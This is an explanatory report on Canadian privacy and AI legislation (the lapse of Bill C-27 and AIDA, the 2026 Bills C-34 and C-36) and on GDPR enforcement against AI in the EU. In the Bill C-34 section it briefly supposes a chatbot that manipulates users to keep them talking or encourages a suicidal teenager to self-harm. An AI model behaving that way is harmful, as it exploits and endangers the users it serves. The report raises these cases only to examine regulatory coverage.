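The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began its study on 26 September 2023, five months after the second reading votes. At the first meeting, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced eight improvements to the bill but did not provide their legal text. Opposition members objected that witnesses could not comment properly on wording they had not seen. Two days later the committee argued about this while the Privacy Commissioner waited to testify.

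The argument resumed on 17 October and took up 90 minutes of a two-hour session with government experts, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. The committee's Liberal chair had to break a tie to keep the hearing going. Brian Masse of the NDP called the episode "a train wreck for no reason". The minister supplied the privacy amendments on 20 October and the AIDA amendments on 28 November.

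ITBusiness.ca reported that the committee had arranged to hear mainly from privacy witnesses first and AI witnesses later. The committee had little time left for the rewritten AIDA. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce counted only five hearings after the minister released the amendments, and businesses could testify at just one. Witness testimony ended on 14 February 2024.

The law firm Gowling WLG counted 31 meetings in its statistical summary of the study, published on Mondaq (2024). Harms from AI came up most often, in 65% of meetings, followed by the proposed privacy tribunal (60%), children's privacy (53%) and exceptions to consent (47%). Most of the leading topics other than AI came from the privacy parts of the bill.

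Gowling WLG counted 69 witnesses, while *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) reports 137, plus 113 written briefs. Gowling WLG's total includes only officials, scholars, industry representatives and lawyers, with no category for advocacy groups or unions. Yet Daniel Konikoff testified for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (House of Commons, *Evidence Number 094*, 2023). The firm may also have drawn its statistics from only part of the study, since 53% of 31 meetings is not close to a whole number.

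The larger figure is probably the better count of everyone who appeared. The committee had published a witness list by April 2024 (McCarthy Tétrault, 2024), so a full count was possible. But Attard-Frost presents all 137 as witnesses on AIDA, which can't be quite right because some came mainly to discuss privacy.

### Stuck on the privacy tribunal

Clause-by-clause review, in which a committee votes on amendments and then on each clause, began in April 2024. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the chair counts 156 amendments to clause 2 alone. That clause contained the entire Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which helps explain the high number. AIDA was in clause 39.

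Members adopted one Conservative privacy amendment, CPC-7, by 11 votes to none after compromising on its wording, according to openparliament.ca. They got no further than CPC-9, which concerned the tribunal.

CPC-9 would have given the tribunal's powers, including the power to impose fines, to the Privacy Commissioner, so that a company could appeal directly to a court. In the House of Commons' *Evidence Number 136* (2024), Perkins calls the tribunal an extra layer of bureaucracy. Opposition parties also feared that the tribunal would delay enforcement and weaken the commissioner, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025).

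The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 23 September record a vote by five Liberals, four Conservatives, one Bloc member and one New Democrat, so the Liberals needed support from the Bloc or the NDP to save the tribunal. Neither party was an obvious ally, since Garon called the tribunal problematic and Masse wanted the government to come back with a proper plan.

Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering CPC-9 for five of the first ten clause-by-clause meetings, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence Number 134* (2024). He was not a neutral witness, but a government that expected to lose the vote had a motive to prolong the debate.

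The Conservatives themselves tried to turn the committee to other business. When it returned from its summer break on 19 September, they first moved to investigate write-offs in a loan programme for young entrepreneurs. The other parties defeated the motion, then turned to Masse's proposal for a study of credit card fees. On 23 September the committee agreed unanimously to spend the next two weeks on credit cards and return to Bill C-27 on 21 October. The Liberals said they hoped to use the pause to negotiate a way past the impasse, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

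On 26 September, the chair told the officials who had come to explain the bill that he had little hope anyone would ask them questions. The committee began with a Conservative demand for documents about a federal clean-technology fund. It then discussed amendment CPC-9 for a few minutes before Perkins proposed a study of electric vehicle subsidies. The chair sent the officials home.

The committee did not return to the bill in October as planned. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show it still studying credit cards on 31 October, and on 21 November the committee confirmed that the bill would wait until at least February 2025. By Gowling WLG's count, members had considered 11 amendments. They had not reached any of the amendments to AIDA, including the minister's new rules for general-purpose systems.

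### The end of the session

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign, and on his advice the Governor General prorogued Parliament the same day. This ended the parliamentary session, and unfinished government bills, including C-27, lapsed with it. The House can vote to restore a bill to the stage it had reached, but Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) called this unlikely in the political climate. By late March the country was heading for an election, and Baker McKenzie's *An Election Is Looming* (2025) explained that the next government would therefore have to reintroduce AIDA or write something new.

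The last stage Bill C-27 completed was second reading. After the committee finished its work, the bill would still have needed to go through report stage and third reading in the House, and then pass the Senate.

### Did AIDA sink privacy reform?

Many people who followed the bill thought that combining privacy and AI rules had hurt it. Gowling WLG describes a "pervasive sense" that bundling hindered progress, and Fasken contrasts the controversy around AIDA with broad agreement that Canada needed privacy reform. The bill's timeline supports only part of this explanation.

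| Period | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to second reading votes | June 2022 to April 2023 | 10 months |
| Wait for the committee's first meeting | April to September 2023 | 5 months |
| Witness hearings | September 2023 to February 2024 | 4½ months |
| Preparation for clause-by-clause review | February to April 2024 | 2 months |
| Spring clause-by-clause meetings | April to May 2024 | 2 months |
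| Summer break, brief return and other studies | May 2024 to January 2025 | 7 months |

Half of the bill's time in Parliament had passed before the committee held its first meeting. AIDA may have lengthened the second reading debate, but the five-month delay that followed is hard to attribute to it. The government had also let Bill C-11 stall, and that bill contained no AI act.

AIDA delayed the bill mostly during the hearings, where it was the most common topic. Five of the minister's eight promised changes concerned it. If the committee had studied only the privacy parts, it could perhaps have finished with witnesses before Christmas 2023 and saved two or three months. But some of the lost time was due to the late amendments, and the minister had also withheld the wording of his privacy changes.

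From the spring of 2024, the dispute over the tribunal explains the impasse better than AIDA does. The tribunal came from Bill C-11, so a privacy bill without AIDA would have run into much the same dispute. The committee could have ended the impasse by voting on CPC-9, with or without AIDA in the bill.

Obstruction made things worse, but neither side's account of it is convincing alone. The Conservatives kept introducing unrelated business, and the Liberals probably talked at length to protect the tribunal. Every party also agreed to deal with credit cards before Bill C-27. The members seem to have decided that more meetings would achieve little until someone changed position.

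Poor consultation explains why AIDA had so few defenders. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) report in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that the government held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill after introducing it, only nine of them with civil society. They argue that such failures delayed AIDA until it died. Attard-Frost also blames exclusionary drafting, vague requirements and a collapsing government. These criticisms help explain the long hearings and the late rewrite, but they explain much less about the deadlock over privacy fines.

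An indirect effect is harder to rule out. The Conservatives disliked AIDA, and finishing the privacy act would have brought the committee closer to voting on AIDA, so they may have been less willing to compromise on clause 2 than on a separate privacy bill. There is no direct evidence of this, and their objections to the tribunal and to the "legitimate interest" exception were reason enough to resist. On balance, AIDA slowed privacy reform, but the tribunal dispute and the government's slow start did more to keep it from passing before prorogation.

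### What a split could have saved

The privacy act would have had its best chance of passing if the government had separated it from the rest of the bill by the summer of 2023. The committee might then have reached the tribunal dispute around the beginning of 2024, leaving most of a year to negotiate and get the bill through the Senate. The government might still have had to give up the tribunal. A split in September 2024 would have saved little time because the committee was still working on the privacy act.

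A separate bill would have been just as exposed to prorogation. Bills on cybersecurity (C-26) and online harms (C-63), which were not part of Bill C-27, also died on 6 January, according to Gowling WLG's article *Privacy and Cyber Bills* (Mondaq, 2025). Fasken noted that the cybersecurity bill died even though it was further along and its aim had cross-party support.

A separate privacy bill would still have faced a complaint about consultation. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, objected that the government had not consulted First Nations nation to nation, and Balsillie and colleagues applied that criticism to every part of Bill C-27.

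AIDA would probably not have become law by January 2025 even if it had been split from Bill C-27, since most advocates of a split wanted the government to consult again and rewrite it. But a separate AI bill could at least have received its own clause-by-clause review. MPs might have voted on whether to extend its definition of harm to groups, or whether its duties for general-purpose systems were strong enough. Under Bill C-27, the committee had to consider 156 amendments to the privacy act before reaching those questions, and it stopped at a disagreement over who should fine companies for privacy violations.

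## Canada's 2026 bills and the change of privacy regulator

The government tried again in June 2026, without the tribunal that had deadlocked the committee or a successor to AIDA. That month it also published a national strategy, "AI for All". According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the strategy signalled that Canada would address AI risks through targeted laws, including a new privacy act, rather than a general AI law.

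Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, reached the House of Commons on 10 June and covers social media and AI chatbots. Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and Gowling WLG notes that it contains nothing like AIDA.

The law firm WeirFoulds describes AI regulation as "unbundled" from the privacy bill. The statutes are separate, but they would share a regulator. Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, and Bill C-36, the privacy bill, would rename it and put it in charge of private-sector privacy. Parliament can vote on the bills separately, but if C-34 failed, C-36 would have no regulator until it was amended.

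### Automated decisions under Bill C-36

Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) compares the two bills and shows that Bill C-36 keeps most of Bill C-27's approach to automated decisions. An automated decision system is any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, from a fixed set of rules to a neural network. A bank's credit-scoring software would count even if a loan officer made the final choice. This definition is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions.

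The duties apply when a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone that "could have a legal or similarly significant effect" on them. The wording in Bill C-27 was "significant impact". The new phrase is closer to the GDPR's and may be slightly narrower, because "similarly" implies a comparison with legal effects. Refusal of a car loan would almost certainly qualify, but a film recommendation would not.

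A company that uses such a system would have to publish a general account of it in plain language. If an affected person asked in writing, the company would also have to explain the result, including the type of personal data used, where the data came from, and the reasons or main factors behind the result.

She could then write to an employee who was able to review the refusal. The 2022 bill had no such step. The provision does not itself require the employee to change the decision or give reasons, and it does not entitle her to have a human make the original decision. She also has to ask for the review, which people rarely do if they don't know software was involved.

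Bill C-36 deals with profiling mainly through its definitions. Personal information would include information "inferred about the individual", a change Cofone had asked the committee to make to Bill C-27. A bank's estimate that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting would therefore be her personal data, and she could ask to see it. A prediction alone can trigger the right to an explanation, so the bank would have to explain a score that had serious consequences for her, whoever made the final decision.

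The consent rules also limit profiling. A company could use personal data without consent for listed business activities, or where it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any foreseeable adverse effect on the person. Neither exception would apply if the purpose was to influence that person's behaviour or decisions, so a shop that profiled customers to steer their purchases could not rely on either. A bank looking for fraud might rely on its legitimate interest, but it would first have to do a privacy impact assessment. This assessment is the closest equivalent in these rules to AIDA's risk assessments, but it covers only effects on the people whose data the company uses.

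The maximum administrative penalty is $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, as it was in 2022. But it applies only to breaches of listed provisions. The list includes the duty to publish information about data practices but, like Bill C-27's list, omits the duties to explain a result and to let someone contest it. A bank that ignored a request for an explanation could therefore face an order to comply, but not an administrative penalty for that breach alone.

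One addition to the list could matter more for AI, because the regulator could now penalise a company for using personal data in a way, or for purposes, that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. This might cover software that guessed applicants' religion from their shopping and gave some of them lower scores. A company could avoid the penalty by showing that it had exercised due diligence.

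Criminal offences would carry fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis by CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. People could also sue for damages, but only after certain outcomes, such as a final finding by the regulator or a conviction. CIPPIC objects that nobody should have to wait for a regulator before seeking redress. The wait would be a particular problem for someone refused a job or a loan, who needs the decision changed quickly.

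### What Bill C-34 asks of chatbot providers

Bill C-34's trigger, by contrast, does not depend on personal data. The bill defines a chatbot service as an online AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can simulate a sustained relationship with a user. Western Standard reports that the relationship might resemble friendship, intimacy or therapy. The definition is plainly aimed at companion chatbots, but it would probably also cover a general assistant that can act as a friend.

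Meeting the definition would not be enough, however. The duties would apply only to services that the government designates by regulation, as the lawyer Sookman (2026) points out. Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists three duties for chatbot providers:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content;
- take emergency measures in crisis situations;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot engages in harmful behaviour.

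Providers would also have to publish a digital safety plan explaining how they meet their obligations. Chatbots would not be allowed to pose as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The maximum administrative penalty is the same as in Bill C-36.

These duties mostly concern what happens between a chatbot and its user. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager to hurt himself, a regulator would have an obvious case. If the regulator read "harmful behaviour" broadly, the duty on such behaviour could also cover a chatbot that manipulated users to keep them talking, even if its developer never intended it to. Bill C-34 could therefore apply to some forms of misalignment.

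Much of this depends on rules that the government has not written, as was the case with AIDA. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) counts dozens of key issues left to regulations. One MP defended this in the October debates by suggesting that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible.

### The AIDA duties that neither bill took over

The 2026 bills cover much less of AI than AIDA would have, but they did not take any protection away, because no company ever had to comply with AIDA.

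The amended AIDA listed seven classes of high-impact use. Bill C-34 covers one of them, the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms. Bill C-36 partly covers another, decisions about services such as loans. Its automated-decision rules entitle an applicant to an explanation, but they omit AIDA's proposed requirement to test the software for bias.

Bill C-36 leaves a larger gap in hiring, the first item on AIDA's list. Outside commercial activities, the bill protects job applicants and employees only in federal works, undertakings and businesses, such as banks, airlines and railways. Someone rejected by a supermarket's recruitment software would generally have to rely on provincial law. The bill also mostly leaves out AI for courts and police. AIDA would have put duties on the companies that built such tools, whereas Bill C-36 exempts federal institutions already covered by the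 Privacy Act, the separate law for government.

Bill C-36 also lacks AIDA's division of duties along the supply chain, and instead follows the usual pattern of privacy law. The bank would have most of the duties, a contractor handling its data would have to secure the data and report breaches, and the firm that built the loan software might have no duties at all.

The largest gap is in general-purpose systems, which AIDA would have required developers to assess and test before release. Bill C-34 includes some of these requirements for designated chatbot services. It also sets rules for labelling AI-generated content and bans chatbots from posing as humans, so AIDA's transparency duties survived better than its safety duties.

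But a developer can supply the same model without a chatbot, for example by selling access to software companies that build coding agents or by publishing the model for anyone to download. A law on online services that simulate relationships would not clearly cover either case. Neither bill would require a developer to test a model's hacking ability before selling these companies access to it. Software that designs proteins from laboratory measurements would fall outside both bills, because it is not a chatbot and uses no personal data.

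Canadian legislators had heard about more extreme risks than these. In 2026 the House of Commons committee responsible for privacy and ethics heard witnesses on smarter-than-human AI, as the industry committee had heard Bengio during its study of Bill C-27. Because a committee can invite any witness it likes, a privacy committee can discuss dangers that have nothing to do with personal data. The hearings are good evidence of that but weak evidence that such discussion leads to rules, since a privacy statute applies only to personal data. The government introduced Bill C-36, also in 2026, with no duties aimed at smarter-than-human AI.

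### The new privacy regulator

Canada's Privacy Commissioner has overseen the private sector under PIPEDA for about 25 years, with limited power to compel companies. He is an Agent of Parliament, which means the House and the Senate both approve his appointment and he reports directly to them. Under Bill C-36, he would oversee only how the federal government handles personal data, under the Privacy Act.

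In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist describes what would replace the current privacy regulator. Cabinet would appoint the five members of the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, the new name for Bill C-34's regulator, and then designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. That commissioner and at least one other member would lead a Privacy and Consumer Data Division. The commission as a whole would also regulate social media and chatbots.

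A complaint about a bank's loan software would go first to the new commissioner, who could investigate, try to settle it, or serve the bank with a notice of contravention. The notice could propose an order and set a penalty. If neither side contested the notice, it would take effect. If either side did, the commission would review the case and could confirm, change or cancel the commissioner's conclusions. The bank could appeal the result to the Federal Court.

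Bill C-36 settles the dispute that stopped Bill C-27. It drops the tribunal and sends appeals to a court, as the opposition had wanted, but gives the tribunal's powers to someone other than the Privacy Commissioner.

It also keeps investigation and review inside one small organisation. The new commissioner could not hear a challenge to his or her own notice, but taking part in the division's work would not by itself disqualify other members from hearing it. There would be five members in all, so those reviewing a case might work closely with the person who brought it.

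Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the expected start of the new rules at about 2030. Until the government brings them into force, companies will answer to the Privacy Commissioner under PIPEDA.

### The argument over the transfer

The government calls Bill C-36 a "cornerstone" of its AI strategy. The bill is meant to give people more control over their data so that they become more confident in AI tools and more willing to adopt them. These are reasons to reform privacy law, but they don't explain why a different body should enforce it.

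Bill C-27 would have let the existing Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders, so tougher enforcement doesn't explain the change of regulator either. The better case for one regulator is that safety and privacy overlap. Under Bill C-34, people who look close to 16 may have to show photo ID or scan their faces to use social media, so a safety measure creates a privacy risk. A chatbot that draws out a lonely user's secrets and then gives him dangerous advice also raises both issues, and one regulator could deal with the whole case. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* reported that some experts praised the plan and others had concerns.

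Geist thinks the merger is a serious mistake. He argues that an Agent of Parliament can stand up to the government in a way that a cabinet appointee cannot. He also argues that most of the commission's members would be concerned with online content, while privacy law governs insurers, airlines and shops, often in matters unrelated to social media. As far as he can tell, no comparable democracy puts its online harms regulator in charge of private-sector privacy. Australia's two regulators signed an agreement in April 2026 to coordinate on age checks and platform safety, which suggests that the overlap is real but does not require a merger.

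He also asks whether the change could threaten the EU's recognition of Canadian privacy law as adequate. That recognition lets personal data flow from Europe to Canada, and it requires an independent data protection authority. The question is open, but it matters to business groups, which raised the same worry during the hearings on Bill C-27.

Bill C-34 requires the commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner on age-verification technology, but according to Geist, the government plans to repeal that requirement once the transfer takes effect. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, discussed the enforcement changes in *Episode 275* of Geist's podcast, Law Bytes. The episode's title describes the policy as "unnecessarily risky".

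The campaign group OpenMedia's main complaint is the conflict of interest. Its *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investors. Scassa had made a similar objection to AIDA. An appointed commission is more independent than an official inside the minister's own department, so the new arrangement is better than AIDA's, but it is worse than the current one for privacy law.

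The text of Bill C-36 partly supports OpenMedia's position. It lets cabinet choose the responsible minister, with the Minister of Industry as the default. It also requires the commission to consult that minister when writing enforcement guidance, including on when to open a case and how to use penalties. Through this consultation, a minister could influence how readily the commission pursues companies in general, but could not dictate a particular decision.

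The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) accepts that the bill improves enforcement and makes algorithmic decisions more transparent. But it sees "scant constraints on AI" and objects that commercial interests and trade obligations have become core considerations. The bill would indeed require the commission to consider economic growth, competition, innovation and Canada's trade obligations wherever relevant. Bill C-27 listed none of these. The best interests of children are also a new factor. None of these factors is decisive, but they would give a company more arguments against a costly order.

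Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne has been more accommodating about Bill C-34, at least on one point. *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reports his view that Parliament could pass both bills, which is a narrower question than who should enforce privacy law.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Bill C-34 was much further along. After three days of debate in October, the House sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December, only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

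OpenMedia's director, Matt Hatfield, raised the new commission's independence when he testified on 17 November. He wanted MPs from all parties to vet nominees, and he wanted every commissioner appointed before the commission could act. According to Schuler in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, he complained that the commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner. Any changes the committee makes to address this would presumably carry over to privacy enforcement, since Bill C-36 builds on the same commission.

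According to MediaPolicy.ca, the main disputes were over the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate. Members risk overlooking the chatbot duties, as they did AIDA in Bill C-27, by focusing on a more contentious part of the same bill. But the Liberals now have a majority, which they lacked during C-27. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to amendments, but the Liberals can vote down the opposition's and are much less likely to lose the bill to a deadlock.

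Bill C-36's position is less clear. It had not been debated at second reading by late July (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026) and was still at that stage in late August, mostly because of the summer break. When members returned in September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn sitting to decide whether the bill would pass. By early December, there was no sign that it had reached a committee.

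## How the EU's data protection law governs AI

The EU restricted some uses of AI through data protection law long before it had an AI law. A 1995 directive limited automated decisions about people, and the GDPR kept that limit, as Article 22, when it took effect in May 2018. The GDPR covers any software that processes personal data, though it never mentions artificial intelligence. It therefore applied to credit scoring from the start and to ChatGPT once OpenAI offered the chatbot to people in Europe in late 2022. The AI Act, still a draft at that point, became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages.

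### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Ending someone's welfare payments has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan may not change their legal rights, but the GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a decision the rule covers.

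Although Article 22 describes a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. A company may still decide automatically in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

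A bank whose software refuses a car loan would probably rely on the contract exception, arguing that it can't process thousands of online applications by hand. It is debatable whether that makes automation necessary or only cheaper. If the exception holds, the applicant can still give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a human to intervene. These rights apply after the software has decided, and they don't guarantee a different decision.

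The weak point of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by adding an employee to the process. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 are meant to prevent this. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. But an applicant can't see how long the employee spent on her file.

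### When a credit score is a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a loan refusal in which a human may have made the final decision. SCHUFA is a private German agency that compares people with others who share their characteristics to predict whether they will repay. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA reported negatively on her. She asked the agency for her data and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

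The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023, interpreting Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes.

The judges held that producing a credit score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the duty to explain the score might fall on a bank that lacked the necessary information, and SCHUFA, which had that information, would not have to share it.

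This ruling puts duties on a supplier as well as on the bank that uses its product, which Canada's amended AIDA would have done by statute. But it does not extend to a firm that only sells scoring software for banks to run, because SCHUFA handles applicants' data itself. The loophole argument also depended on there being three parties, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores and has a loan officer sign off on them. The Court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

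After the ruling, SCHUFA could continue credit scoring only under one of the three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### The right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

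An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK a better explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing more. She went back to court, and the new court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the calculation.

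In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a full account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, a bank could tell a car-loan applicant that her application would have succeeded if she had not missed a payment in March.

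A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. This matters for neural networks, whose developers often can't say why a particular input led to a particular output. A lender that uses one to refuse loans automatically has to explain the refusals honestly or stop using it for that purpose.

The CJEU also found that Austrian law breached the GDPR by generally denying people access to information if this would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

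The right can work slowly. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. Even with a good explanation, CK might learn only that her address lowered her score, and not whether addresses predict unpaid phone bills.

### How the GDPR reaches general-purpose models

Article 22 of the GDPR has little bearing on a chatbot that drafts letters, because drafting a letter is not a decision about anyone. The GDPR applies to general-purpose models mainly through their training data.

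OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority that 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It licensed the rest, and also trained its models on users' conversations and material from its own trainers (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). An archive like Common Crawl contains many CVs, forum arguments and news stories about private people, so a developer that copies it needs a legal basis under the GDPR and has to inform those people.

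The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires developers to have a legal basis for training AI on personal data. Consent is impractical when the data includes millions of people, and a contract can't cover someone who has never used the product, so developers are left with legitimate interest. People can object to training on this basis, but only if they know it is happening.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

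On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

The bug prompted the investigation, but the order's findings extended beyond it. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists four: OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and there was no check on users' ages.

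In April the Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training and choose consent or legitimate interest instead. It also had to explain how it used data, let people object, and correct false statements about them, or erase the statements if it couldn't correct them. Later deadlines covered an age-verification system and a media campaign to tell Italians about the training.

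ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the list of changes. OpenAI published a notice about training data, gave everyone in Europe an opt-out form, and let users keep their chats out of training. It required new users to give their birth date and blocked those whose stated age was under 13. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. It agreed to erase inaccurate information about people but said that correcting it was technically impossible for now.

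The investigation continued until November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023. The Garante announced the decision on 20 December, together with an order for OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet (Garante Privacy, 2024).

In Chiara's account, the findings were narrow. OpenAI had reported the data breach to the Irish authority but not to the Garante. It could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis before launching ChatGPT. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not mention training on other people's data. It had no age checks until the Garante intervened, and it had run the 2023 media campaign without agreeing the content with the Garante.

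Two questions that matter more for AI went to Ireland, where OpenAI had by then set up its European base: whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data at all, and whether false statements about people breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. The Garante regarded both as continuing matters that it could no longer decide.

The case then failed over jurisdiction. Under the EU's one-stop shop, when a company has its main EU office in one country, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU office on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then.

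The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed and annulled the whole decision on 18 March. The GDPR has no rule for when a company acquires an EU office partway through a case, so the judge relied on 2019 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities. Under that guidance, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the violations before knowing which authority had the right to investigate them. Other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

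The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is fair about the fine, but the Irish authority can still take up the violations. Garante Privacy has "temporarily" removed the text of its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), according to a notice on the page.

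It is unclear how strictly Ireland will enforce the law. The Irish authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies by September 2025, according to a figure from the advocacy group noyb cited in PPC Land (2026). Billions of euros in fines were under appeal, so the figure doesn't prove that the authority is reluctant to enforce it, but it suggests that a company may wait years before paying anything.

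The ruling leaves national authorities some room to act quickly. The GDPR allows them to take provisional measures in urgent cases even when another authority leads. An authority can also act alone against a company with no EU office, as the Garante did with ChatGPT in 2023. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

### The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024

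The Irish authority had meanwhile asked for common guidance on AI models from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, three days before the Garante announced its fine.

The European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, contrary to some developers' argument that the GDPR stops applying once training ends because a model holds only numbers. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary prompts, is insignificant. A model that outputs a private person's phone number when asked would fail this test.

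The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted that legitimate interest can justify training AI models on personal data, subject to a three-step test. The developer's interest must be lawful, clear and real. Using the personal data must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive alternative. The developer must also weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data. The outcome depends partly on how those people could reasonably expect their data to be used, taking into account whether they had made it public. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* mentions two of the board's examples of possible legitimate interests: a conversational agent that assists users and AI that improves cybersecurity.

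Unlawful training can also affect later use of a model. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the original breach should not make later use unlawful if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, authorities have to judge case by case whether the breach affects later use. They can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) did not rule out erasing the model itself.

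The opinion gives developers more of a method than an answer. It left out automated decisions, profiling, sensitive data and impact assessments. PPC Land reports that a March 2026 comparison of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions found that authorities disagree deeply over which legal bases allow the training of generative models. Developers with similar data could therefore get different answers from different authorities.

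### What the Italian case changed in ChatGPT

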